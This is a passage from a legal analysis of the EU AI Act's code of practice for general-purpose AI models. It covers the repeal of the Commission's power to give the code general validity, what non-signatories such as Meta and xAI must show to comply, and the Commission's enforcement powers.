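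This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the view that general validity would have created new duties. The Parliament would have had no vote on the implementing act either, yet Article 56(6) did not require the signatories to represent the industry. The omission is much easier to understand if the duties came from the AI Act, which the Parliament had already approved, and the implementing act only recognised one way of meeting them. The member states' vote on the implementing act does not resolve the difficulty, because the Council also consists of member states' governments and the court did not consider their vote enough for parental leave.

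The CJEU dealt with the Commission's freedom to refuse in *EPSU v Commission*, C-928/19 P. In 2015 unions and employers in central government agreed on rules for informing and consulting civil servants, and asked the Commission to propose a Council decision. The Commission refused in 2018, pointing out that national governments control central administrations and that many member states already had rules on the subject. EPSU, the European federation of public service unions, took the Commission to court.

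EPSU lost its appeal in 2021. The CJEU held that a joint request does not oblige the Commission to make a proposal, even if the agreement is lawful and its signatories are representative. The Commission may decide whether a proposal would serve the EU's general interest, and courts review that decision only lightly.

Google or Mistral would have had even less chance of forcing the Commission to give the code general validity, since Article 56(6) gave signatories no right to request it. Suppose Mistral, having paid for the evaluations in the code, had wanted its competitors to pay for them too. It could have lobbied the Commission, but it is hard to see what legal claim it could have brought if the Commission had declined.

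### The powers side by side

| Feature | German extension today | EU agreement under Article 155(2) TFEU | General validity under former Article 56(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Unions and employers | European unions' and employers' organisations | Thirteen independent experts |
| Who may ask | Both sides, jointly | The signatories, jointly | The article gave nobody a right to ask |
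| Support required | No fixed percentage, but approval by a committee of employers and unions | Sufficiently representative signatories and a Council vote | None from providers, but a vote by a committee of member states |
| Public-interest test | Yes | Not in the article, but the Commission weighs the EU's interest | None stated |
| Effect on outsiders | The agreement binds them | Usually a directive, which national law applies to them | Disputed, most likely none |
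| Freedom to comply another way | None, apart from giving workers better terms where the agreement sets a minimum | Depends on the directive | Alternative adequate means, unless the code became the only yardstick or directly binding |
| Duration | Until the agreement expires or the ministry ends the extension | Until the EU changes or repeals the measure | Not specified |
| Remedies | Labour courts can declare the extension invalid for everyone | An action for annulment, which is difficult for outsiders | An action for annulment, or a challenge to the act when contesting a fine |

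The German procedure puts more checks on the decision to bind outsiders than the AI Act power did. Affected companies get a hearing, their national organisations can block the extension, and the ministry must find that it is in the public interest. The adequacy assessment of the code did not replace these checks, because it examined whether the code covered Articles 53 and 55, not whether the Commission had good reason to impose it on companies that preferred another method.

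The AI Act provided for broad consultation, and the member states could have stopped a bad implementing act. But a legislature that wanted the effect of extension would probably have looked at how extension laws protect non-signatories, and nothing in Article 56(6) suggests that anyone did.

### New duties and existing ones

The biggest difference is that non-signatory AI providers have legal duties even without an extension. Geotech had to pay SOKA-BAU €19,800 for every €100,000 in gross wages only because the labour agreement was extended. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act apply to providers whether or not they sign the code, so Meta would have had to document its models and have a copyright policy even if the Commission had never approved a code. General validity could at most have settled how Meta had to meet those duties or prove that it had met them, unless it somehow allowed the Commission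 to add new ones.

The contrast is slightly weaker than this suggests, because employers also have duties before an agreement is extended. German law already entitles workers to paid holiday. According to the German government, Geotech had claimed €100,000 back from the fund for holiday pay it had given its staff. The extension therefore partly reorganised how the industry paid for holiday that employers already owed.

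Even so, the duty to contribute was new. Geotech would still have owed the 19.8% if it had set up a generous holiday and pension scheme of its own. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer that has not signed the Safety and Security chapter meets its legal obligation if it can show that its own testing satisfies Article 55.

This difference reflects the purpose of each law. A collective agreement on pay is meant to stop employers competing by paying less, so an extension has to hold everyone to the same minimum. Employers can still pay more, and €22 an hour is clearly better than €20. Safety testing can't be ranked on a scale like this. A developer may think that six weeks of testing by its own experts reveals more than two weeks by outsiders, and the AI Office may disagree. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to allow alternative means of compliance.

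If methods are hard to compare, that could also be a reason for a common standard, because the AI Office will have to spend a long time examining each company's own approach, and a company may exploit this to delay. Extending the code to non-signatories would have spared the AI Office that work. The Act still allows alternatives, but it shifts much of the work to non-signatories by requiring them to show that their alternatives are adequate.

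### Would an exclusive yardstick have closed the gap?

A supporter of the labour-law comparison could reply that a rule about proof can have the same effect as a new duty. If general validity had made the code the only standard for judging compliance, the hypothetical developer with the in-house testing team would in practice have had to hire outside evaluators.

The reply succeeds for a measure like this. The developer would not care much whether the Commission fined it for lacking outside evaluators or for failing to prove, without them, that its testing was adequate. The distinction between a duty and a matter of evidence would be accurate but would not help the company much.

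The reply fails for measures with no basis in the Act, which, if Ebers was right, included the third draft's robots.txt check. A yardstick can only test compliance with an existing duty, whereas an extended collective agreement can create new ones. The extension itself made SOKA-BAU's contributions compulsory, so they did not need to correspond to a duty in another law.

If the code had been the only yardstick for compliance, general validity would have been much closer to the extension of labour agreements, though still not the same. This supports the labour model less than it seems to, because the closer the resemblance, the more surprising it would be that lawmakers included no public-interest test, no measure of support and no hearing for the companies affected. It is more plausible that they left out these safeguards because they did not think they were binding anyone.

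### A code without bargaining parties

Describing the code as something to extend is also a problem. When the German ministry extends a collective agreement, it widens the reach of an existing contract. A union and employers have bargained over that contract, each making concessions, and it binds their members. This bargaining is part of the reason to trust the result, because each side has an interest in resisting terms that would hurt it.

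The independent experts who wrote the code could include a measure without the providers' consent, and there was no formal vote on the final version. Companies could then choose whether to sign, and the code committed none of them to anything until they did. By signing, a company showed that it was willing to follow a code the experts had written.

Providers had some bargaining power. The Commission would have been embarrassed if every major developer had refused to sign the code, so the drafters had reason to learn what the companies would not accept. This may be why they dropped the robots.txt check, although they could have had other reasons. Even so, the companies were negotiating with experts and officials, and no organisation had a mandate to speak for the people the safety measures are meant to protect. Civil society groups could comment, but they could not withhold agreement as a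 union can.

Signatories to the code are also less tightly bound. In Germany, an employer that leaves its association remains bound by the collective agreement until that agreement ends, whereas an AI company can withdraw its signature from the code at any time. If general validity had worked like extension, Google could have withdrawn from the code and still had to follow it, and Meta would have had the same obligations without signing. The Act's provisions on joining the code would then have served very little purpose.

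## What a provider that declined to sign must do

The Commission has never given the code general validity, so a provider that declined to sign has only the duties in the Act. These include showing the Commission how it complies, by a method it chooses.

### The wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2)

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers who do not adhere to an approved code or do not comply with a European harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". *Article 55* uses the same wording for providers of models with systemic risk.

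The "or" looks like a drafting error. There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models yet, so on a literal reading even signatories such as Google and OpenAI would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. That can't be right, because the same paragraph lets providers rely on a code until a standard is published. The sentence makes sense only if it covers just those providers that follow neither a code nor a standard.

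The company must "demonstrate" its compliance, so the burden of proof is on it. The hypothetical developer with the in-house testing team may have tested its model thoroughly, but it also needs records that convince an outsider. The Act prescribes no form or deadline for this proof. It is also unclear whether the company must come forward or may wait to be asked. The phrase "for assessment by the Commission" suggests that it should submit something, yet Article 53(1) lets providers keep their technical documentation until an authority requests it.

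A non-signatory's "alternative" means of compliance may copy most of the code and depart from the rest. The provider's duties stay the same, and some of them leave little room for a different approach. Every provider must publish its summary of training content using the AI Office's template, and Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The copyright policy leaves more freedom, and Article 55 leaves the most. It requires evaluation with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but the field is so young that experts can reasonably disagree about what those are.

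The Act does not define "adequate". The best guide may be the Commission's adequacy assessment of the code, which examined whether the code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. If the word means the same thing in both places, a provider's own method also has to cover those obligations, but it does not have to match the code.

The Commission, in practice the AI Office, decides whether a non-signatory's method is good enough. The Commission and the AI Board each published an assessment of the code, but a non-signatory has no right to an assessment from either, and neither article obliges the Commission to reply. A company could therefore submit its evidence and wait two years without learning whether its method is good enough.

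### What the Commission expects to receive

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines restate the rule. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines describe adherence to a code as a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance and leave non-signatories to show alternative means of compliance.

The European Commission is more specific in its answers to companies considering signing. A non-signatory will have to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis". It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, throughout each model's life. The Commission's reason is that the AI Office will know less about how such a company complies and will typically need more detail, including about changes the company makes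 to a model.

A gap analysis compares what a company does with what a reference document recommends, item by item. Here the reference document is the code. The imaginary developer's analysis might include these entries:

| Measure in the code | What the developer does | Its argument |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators test the model, in most cases | A separate in-house team tests it for several weeks | Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not name the tester |
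| The terms and conditions ban infringing uses | The developer warns customers about copyright | Article 53 requires a copyright policy, not this clause |
| The provider can record information on the Model Documentation Form | The developer gives the same information in its own format | Annex XI fixes the contents, not the layout |

The difference in format should cause no trouble. The argument about outside evaluators could go on for months.

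### Whether the gap analysis makes the code a yardstick

If every non-signatory has to explain its compliance by reference to the code, the code starts to resemble the only standard for compliance, which general validity probably would not have made it. The company has to study each measure and justify each departure. When the AI Office is not persuaded, adopting the measure will often be the easiest response.

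The AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, offer some support for this worry. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, and how much access they give to external evaluators. Article 55 expressly requires cybersecurity, but access for external evaluators comes from the code. But the AI Office could have taken that question from recital 114, which mentions independent external testing, and asking about a practice does not make it a requirement.

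If Mätzler is right that the AI Office expects non-signatories to comply with the code's three chapters in another way, the Office has quietly made the code, rather than the Act, the standard they must meet. But that wording is his paraphrase, and he may have been using shorthand.

The AI Office also has a practical reason to rely on the code. Shortly before enforcement was due to start, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the office's evaluation unit at 36. A unit that small can compare a company's measures with a familiar list much faster than it can judge an unfamiliar method.

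But the Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example, so a company may explain itself in another way. A comparison can also help the company by showing that it tests for longer than the code requires or covers a risk the code omits. The AI Office also needs some reference point, and the word "adequate" does not provide one.

The Commission found that the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so a provider that carries out the code meets them. A provider that leaves out a measure may still meet them in another way. The AI Office has reason to ask what the provider does instead, but the omission is an infringement only if the provider fails to meet Article 53 or 55.

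A company still has reason to be careful about what it writes in its gap analysis. If the Commission later finds an infringement, the analysis will show that the company knew about the measure and decided against it, which makes it hard to plead ignorance. It can also show that the company thought seriously about the risk and had a reason for its choice.

On balance, the code has become the starting point for arguments about compliance, but not the only standard. Cases like that of the imaginary developer will show whether non-signatories really have the alternative that Article 55(2) offers. They do if the AI Office accepts good in-house testing from them. If it always ends up insisting on outside evaluators, they will have to follow the code without the committee vote that general validity would have required.

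### Requests for information

The Commission usually begins by requesting information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It may ask for the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

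The AI Office headed its August letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv reported that if a company ignores one, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. The Act does not require a reminder before a fine, so a company can't count on getting one.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send its safety questions to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. That fits the warning that companies the AI Office knows less well will get more letters. She did not say which companies had received letters. Separately, the Commission put questions about copyright to more than 30 AI companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

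Some of the 30 had probably not signed the code, since the public list has never named more than 28 companies that signed it in full. The list may be incomplete, because the Commission names only signatories that agree to appear.

Companies that signed the code can also face questions from the Commission after a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

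### Evaluations by the Commission

If a provider's reply leaves the AI Office without enough information to assess compliance, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Office may also do so to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

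Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to copy it. It may also ask to use the infrastructure that hosts the model and to have every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did.

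The imaginary developer hires no outside evaluators because it does not want to give them early access. If its account of its in-house tests leaves the AI Office unsure, the Commission can send its own evaluators. They must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must check their independence, including any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an evaluator on those grounds, but it has no veto. A signatory that hires outside evaluators can choose them itself.

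### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure:

- Steps to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, under which providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.
- Measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one at Union level.
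- Restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item does not mention Article 55. If a provider has no copyright policy, the Commission can tell it to adopt one. If a provider's safety testing is poor, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk before it could ask for mitigation. It could also fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or restrict the model, which requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". It would be odd if the Commission could withdraw a model for weak testing but not order the provider to test it better. A court might interpret the text to allow such an order, but the wording gives a non-signatory an argument against it.

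Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

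The provider of a systemic-risk model can also settle by offering commitments to reduce the risk during a structured dialogue, which the AI Office may open before it requests a measure. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For a company that dislikes the code, this may be the closest thing to official approval of its own method. However, the company could not withdraw from its commitments at will, as a signatory can withdraw from the code.

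### Fines and what they depend on

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the imaginary developer had a turnover of €4 billion, the maximum fine would be €120 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The article does not specify whether a parent company's turnover counts, which could greatly change the maximum for a provider in a larger group.

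The same maximum fine applies whether a provider breaches the Act, gives misleading answers, ignores a measure the Commission has requested or refuses access for an evaluation. A provider with excellent safety practices could therefore still face a large fine for refusing to cooperate with the AI Office.

To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. This requirement is hard to apply to the duty to demonstrate compliance. Suppose a provider tested its model well but sent the AI Office only a two-page summary and refused to add to it. The Commission could argue that Article 55(2) says providers "shall demonstrate" their means of compliance, so failing to demonstrate them is itself an infringement. The provider could reply that its real duty is to test the model, and that the Commission must prove it did not. The wording favours the Commission. Even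 so, the fine must reflect the gravity of the infringement, and explaining tests poorly is less serious than not testing the model.

When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must also take into account commitments that the provider made in a relevant code or in a structured dialogue. The article does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that promised measures and carried out most of them would expect a lower fine. One that signed and then ignored its promises might get no credit, and the Commission could treat the broken promises as a sign that the company knew what it should have done. A provider that did not sign has no code commitments to point to, but it can partly make up for this by offering commitments in a structured dialogue.

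Before it issues a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information or for access to a model restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years in most cases. Non-signatories can expect more of these requests, so they may remain exposed to fines for longer.

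### Meta, if it still refuses

Meta has signed none of the code's three chapters, so it must show by its own means that it meets every duty in Article 53. If a model carries systemic risk, Meta must do the same for the duties in Article 55, and it cannot use the open-source exemption to avoid the documentation duties.

The duties already apply to models that Meta has placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to bring earlier models into compliance. These include Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024 and reported training with about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, well over the threshold.

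Meta can start from the Frontier AI Framework it published in February 2025, which set out how it would handle the risk that its models help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The code's Safety and Security chapter also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. In a gap analysis based on the 2025 framework alone, Meta would have had to explain how it dealt with those two risks, or why it thought Article 55 did not require it to.

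It is unclear what Meta has sent to the AI Office, or whether the AI Office has asked for anything. Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked in August, but neither did Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, so its silence is weak evidence either way. It is also unclear how a recall would work for a model that anyone can download. The Commission could stop Meta from distributing new copies in the EU, but Meta cannot delete the copies that other people already have.

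Even if Meta gave a complete answer on its models, it would still face a separate regime for AI systems. The 2026 amendment put the Commission in charge of AI systems in very large online platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, and of systems that a company builds on its own model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft procedural rules that the Commission published for this regime on 12 October 2026.

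### xAI, with one chapter signed

The European Commission lets xAI rely on the code for Article 55 but not for Article 53. xAI therefore has to show by other means that its documentation, its copyright policy and the information it gives companies that build on its models are adequate.

The Act does not address partial signature and refers only to providers who adhere to "an approved code of practice". On a strict reading, xAI, which signed one chapter of three, does not adhere to the code and would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance for Article 55 as well. On a generous reading, it adheres to a code and need not demonstrate anything further. The Commission's chapter-by-chapter approach is more sensible than either and fits the division between Articles 53(4) and 55(2), but no court has confirmed it.

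Most of what xAI still has to prove is simpler than the safety work. Annexes XI and XII list what the documentation must contain, so xAI and the regulator can check it against the law without arguing about the code. Compliance on copyright is harder to show, because the Act requires a policy but gives little guidance on what a good one includes.

Yet xAI has opted out in the area where the Commission can act most easily. The Commission can request measures to comply with Article 53 without evaluating the model first. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on xAI's models can also complain if they do not get the information they need. And if the Commission fined xAI over copyright, it is doubtful that promises about safety testing would count as commitments in a "relevant"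 code.

### A signatory that withdraws

A signatory may leave at any time, and the Commission mentions no notice period. After leaving, the company must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for whatever it still offers on the EU market. The easiest way would be to keep doing what it did as a signatory, because its gap analysis would then show no gaps and it would already have the records to prove it.

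A company is more likely to leave because it wants to drop a measure in the code. For example, a signatory that decides to replace paid outside evaluators with its own staff could withdraw, keep every other measure and defend that single change. This would be much less work than Meta's task, but it could be more awkward, since the AI Office would want to know why the company once thought outside evaluation worthwhile.

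After a company withdraws from the code, the Commission can still fine it, within the usual five years, for breaches of Article 53 or 55 that it committed as a signatory. It is unclear whether the company would keep the credit for commitments it honoured during that time. Article 101 refers to commitments "made" in codes, which could include ones the company has since abandoned, but the Commission would have a good case for giving those less weight.

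It is not certain that a company has to sign. The Act refers to providers that "adhere" to a code and does not mention signatures. A company that left the code but continued to follow every measure might claim that it still adhered. That argument would probably fail, because the Commission links adherence to its signature form and a regulator needs to know who has made a promise. The failure might not matter much, since a company that follows the whole code can easily show that its means of compliance are adequate.

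A signatory could also lose the benefit of signing without withdrawing, if the AI Office updates the code and the company does not sign the new version. This would depend on whether the AI Office and the Board still considered the old text adequate, which the Act leaves open. Because a review is due at least every two years, many signatories are more likely to end up in this position than to break publicly with the code.

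### Refusal under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act does not treat refusal to join a code as evidence against a company. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to doing so. Under its recital 104, if a platform refuses "without proper explanations" the Commission's invitation to take part in a code of conduct, the Commission may take the refusal into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. Under the AI Act, the Commission takes commitments under a code into account only when setting the amount of a fine, after finding an infringement.

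The practical difference between the two Acts is smaller than it sounds. A recital cannot create a rule, and even under the Digital Services Act, a refusal would be only one consideration. The AI Act is also stricter in one respect, because it requires every non-signatory to prove that its own method is adequate, even if it had good reasons for not signing.

Meta published its objections to the code, while Alibaba and DeepSeek seem to have given none. That difference would matter under the platform rule. Under the AI Act, the Chinese companies' silence does not count against them, and Meta's complaint that the code goes too far is not evidence that Meta has tested its models properly.

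## Why the power was repealed in July 2026

The 2026 amendment that removed the sentence on general validity was mostly about other things. It is an omnibus, a single law that changes many provisions at once, and it formed part of a Commission package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Its urgent purpose was to postpone the requirements for high-risk AI systems before they took effect on 2 August 2026. It dealt with codes of practice in one recital and two rewritten paragraphs.

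### The Commission's proposal

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Its explanatory memorandum listed nine main measures, none of which concerned codes of practice. The Commission mentioned the repeal only in the memorandum's notes on individual amendments, where it explained that points 15 and 16 would remove its powers to give codes "general validity in the Union".

That line shows that, by November 2025 at least, the Commission thought its approval would also have given codes on AI-generated content general validity. The 2024 text had left this open, because the old Article 50(7) let the Commission approve those codes but did not mention general validity.

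In draft recital 23, the Commission justified the repeal by saying that harmonised conditions for applying the Act should exist "only where strictly necessary", and that three provisions did not meet this test. Two contained the powers to approve codes. The third, Article 72(3), required the Commission to adopt a template for the plans that providers of high-risk AI systems use to monitor their products after sale. The Commission explained that dropping the template would give companies more flexibility, but it did not separately explain why the powers to approve codes should go.

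Member states had a chance to ask why the European Commission wanted to give up its power to approve codes, but the Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for their representatives in December, does not give a reason. The slides attribute the end of the template to a "strong call by stakeholders" and answer a question about the purpose of the labelling codes.

The Commission's proposal to remove the power also contained a mistake. Point 16 replaced only the first subparagraph of Article 56(6), on the adequacy assessment, while the sentence on general validity was in the second. If lawmakers had adopted the text as drafted, the removal would have appeared only in the recital. A recital cannot delete part of an article, so the Commission would probably have kept the power.

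### France's objection and the Council's new reason

In January 2026 the Council's presidency, which led the talks among member states, proposed its first changes. Its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026), shows that the presidency wanted governments to have enough say over whether the labelling codes were adequate, and proposed to involve them through the AI Board. The presidency also credited the EU's data protection authorities, who had issued a joint opinion on 20 January, with changes on sensitive personal data and fundamental-rights bodies, but not with any change on codes.

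France wanted to keep the implementing acts. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments from 21 member states on the presidency's second draft. Only France commented on recital 23, and it asked for the whole recital to be deleted. It argued that implementing acts involve member states directly in decisions for which they bear most of the practical and budgetary consequences, and that involving them early would simplify matters by reducing the risk of conflicting interpretations and later revisions.

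This was a change of emphasis for a government that in 2023 had wanted codes instead of binding rules for AI models. The two positions are compatible, since a country can prefer codes and still want a vote on them.

France's argument works better for the other two powers than for the general-purpose AI code. National authorities supervise many high-risk AI systems and much of the labelling of AI-generated content, so they would have to work with a bad template or labelling code. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, so there are no competing national interpretations of Article 55 for a committee vote to reconcile. The Commission also pays for most of the enforcement. France could have argued that governments deserve a vote on how companies manage risks as serious as biological weapons, but its comment did not.

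The presidency kept the repeal in its third draft and added to recital 23 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so an implementing act to approve them is not strictly necessary. It described this as "further justification" for the repeal in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a note dated 6 March. The deadline for member states' comments had passed eight days before the note, so the addition may have been a reply to France, although the note does not mention any government.

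### From the March positions to the July law

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March. The Parliament adopted its own on 26 March according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), or on 25 March according to a note by the Council of the EU (2026). The two institutions began negotiations with the Commission on 26 March and had agreed on most of the law by 17 April.

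A table that the Council of the European Union used in the negotiations, dated 8 May, sets out the three positions beside the agreed text:

| Point | Commission | Parliament | Council | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for no longer approving codes | Harmonised conditions only where strictly necessary | The same | Adds the codes' limited legal effect and lack of a presumption of conformity | The Council's version |
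| Part of Article 56(6) to replace | First subparagraph | First subparagraph | Whole paragraph | Whole paragraph |
| Whose opinion the Commission must weigh when assessing a code for AI models | The Board's | The Board's and that of other competent authorities | The Board's | The Board's |
| Assessment of labelling codes | The Commission may assess them | The Commission must assess them | The Commission and the Board may assess them | The Commission must assess them and weigh the Board's opinion |

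The Parliament edited only the part of recital 23 on monitoring high-risk systems. It accepted the Commission's reason for ending the approval of codes and copied the faulty instruction to replace the first subparagraph. The Council corrected that instruction. Neither institution entered the talks wanting to keep general validity, so they had no disagreement over the repeal itself.

They reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June, the final law is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. Recital 23 had by then become recital 41.

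An EU law normally enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August. The lawmakers chose the third day, 27 July, because most of the AI Act was about to start applying on 2 August and they wanted the high-risk postponements in place by then. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models also began on 2 August, six days after its power to give the code general validity ended. That gap therefore looks like a by-product of the high-risk timetable. With the usual delay, the Commission would have held both powers for eleven days.

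### The new Article 56(6)

The rewritten paragraph does more than remove the sentence on general validity. It also changes who decides whether a code is adequate:

| Task | 2024 text | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor whether participants achieve the code's objectives | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Assess whether the code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
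| Publish the assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
| Approve the code and give it general validity | Commission, after a vote by member states | Nobody |

Replacing the AI Office with the Commission changes little, because the office is part of the Commission. The Board has lost more influence, since under the 2024 text it assessed codes alongside the AI Office, and now the Commission decides. The 2024 text did not specify what would happen if the Board and the office disagreed. The amendment does not define "utmost account", but the phrase normally means that an authority must consider an opinion seriously and have good reasons for departing from it, without being bound by it.

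Suppose the next version of the code drops external evaluation, and the Board, on which the member states sit, considers the code inadequate. Before the amendment, the Board was one of the two bodies responsible for assessing the code, so it would have published that conclusion, and signatories could not have been sure it was safe to rely on the code. Now the Commission can find the code adequate anyway, as long as it has dealt properly with the Board's objections.

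Member states have therefore lost influence twice, first when they lost their vote in the committee and then when the Board lost its equal role in the assessment. France had objected to the first loss, which is partly theoretical because member states could have voted only if the Commission had proposed an implementing act. The second loss affects a procedure that the Commission actually uses.

The change makes no practical difference for the current code, since the Commission and the Board both found that code adequate in August 2025. Lawmakers rewrote the whole paragraph but kept the duplicated duty to monitor the code's objectives.

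### Whether the stated reason holds up

As an account of how the code works, recital 41 is accurate, since signatories could already rely on the code without an implementing act.

The limited legal effect of an unapproved code is weaker as an argument for repeal, because general validity was the one way a code might have gained greater legal effect. If general validity would have added something important, that limited effect was no reason to abolish it.

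The argument works only if general validity would have added little. That is nearly true if general validity meant recognition, as seems most likely. Signatories have lost only the chance of some extra security, and they now depend on an assessment that the Commission can revise after hearing from the Board.

If general validity would have made the code binding, or the only measure of compliance, the repeal removed a powerful tool for dealing with non-signatories such as Meta. There might have been good reasons to give it up, including the risk of locking in safety methods too early. But the repeal would then have been a policy choice about non-signatories, and recital 41 does not discuss them.

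Simplification alone does not convincingly explain the repeal either. The power cost companies nothing, because the Commission never had to use it and apparently never did. By contrast, the Commission had to adopt the template for high-risk systems, and companies would have had to work with it. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal could save €297 million to €433 million, but in the memorandum it attributed none of this to the change on codes. Abolishing the power did assure non-signatories that no future Commission could use it to make the code compulsory. The Commission did not mention this benefit, perhaps because it had already told companies that they could comply in other ways.

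A better explanation is that the Commission wanted the Act to match what it had done in August 2025. As long as the Act contained a procedure for approving codes, someone could argue that the Commission had skipped a necessary step. The Council's addition to the recital counters this argument by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". No document in the negotiations gives this as the Commission's motive, but it would explain why the Commission asked lawmakers to remove a power that did it no harm.

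### What a 2026 recital can prove about the 2024 text

Recital 41, which contains the lawmakers' only explanation of why codes no longer need approval, gives some support to the recognition reading of general validity. The lawmakers treated approval as unnecessary because codes have little legal effect, which makes sense only if they believed that approval would not have changed that effect much. The same reasoning counts against Ebers's view that approval would have created a presumption of conformity. If it had, the codes' lack of such a presumption would have been a reason to keep the power.

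But different lawmakers passed the 2024 Act and the 2026 repeal. Voters had elected a new Parliament in between, and the passage about limited legal effect came from the Council's presidency more than two years after negotiators settled the original wording. A legislature can change a law for the future, but its opinion of what an earlier legislature meant carries about as much weight as any other well-informed reader's, unless it passes a rule that expressly governs the past, which a recital cannot do.

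It is also unclear whether the recital covers codes with general validity, because it refers to codes in general and never uses that term. The presidency may have been describing codes as they stood in March 2026, when none appears to have had that status. If so, the passage doesn't show what the status would have added. The presidency was also defending the repeal against at least one government that opposed it, which gave it a reason to make the power sound unimportant.

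Recital 41 is better evidence of what the law means now. It is part of the law that created the new Article 56(6), so a court could use it to confirm that a positive adequacy assessment is enough for signatories. A dispute about the old power is unlikely to reach a court, because there seems to be no implementing act to challenge.

### The drafting loose ends

The amendment left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The European Union's list of changes shows none between Article 50 and Article 56, and the consolidated text of both articles still refers to "an approved code of practice", although the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving one. Lawmakers could have ended the earlier dispute over the word by replacing it with "assessed as adequate", but they put that phrase only in the recital.

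Recital 41 does not fully solve the problem. It provides that providers should be able to "rely" on an adequate code, but the first sentence of Article 53(4) already uses that verb and never required approval. The word "approved" appears later in the paragraph, in the sentence on who must show alternative means of compliance. A lawyer could therefore accept the recital and still argue for the strict reading of that sentence. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would make signatories prove their compliance twice.

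The recital also cites the wrong article. It allows providers to rely on codes under "Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)", but Article 54 is about the representatives that providers outside the EU must appoint. The Council almost certainly meant Article 55(2), on models with systemic risk. The mistake was in the Council's March text and remained after the May deal and the final legal revision. It should do no harm, because Article 55(2) itself lets providers rely on codes, and the EU can publish a correction.

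Recital 41 also overstates the repeal. It says lawmakers amended Article 50(7) to remove the Commission's power to adopt implementing acts, but they removed only the power to approve an adequate labelling code. The Commission can still adopt an implementing act to set common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

Recital 117 of the original Act still describes the Commission's power to give a code general validity. EU lawmakers rarely amend the recitals of an existing law, and they did not change this one. Anyone who reads the 2024 recitals without checking the amended Article 56 could reasonably conclude that the power still exists.

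## What can still bind non-signatories

The repeal ended the Commission's power to give the code general validity, but the Commission can still set rules for companies that refused to sign. Some of its powers, such as fining, apply to one company at a time. Other parts of the Act apply to the whole industry, or would give every company another way to comply.

| Route | Who decides | Whom it binds | May a provider comply another way? | How far it has got |
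|---|---|---|---|---|
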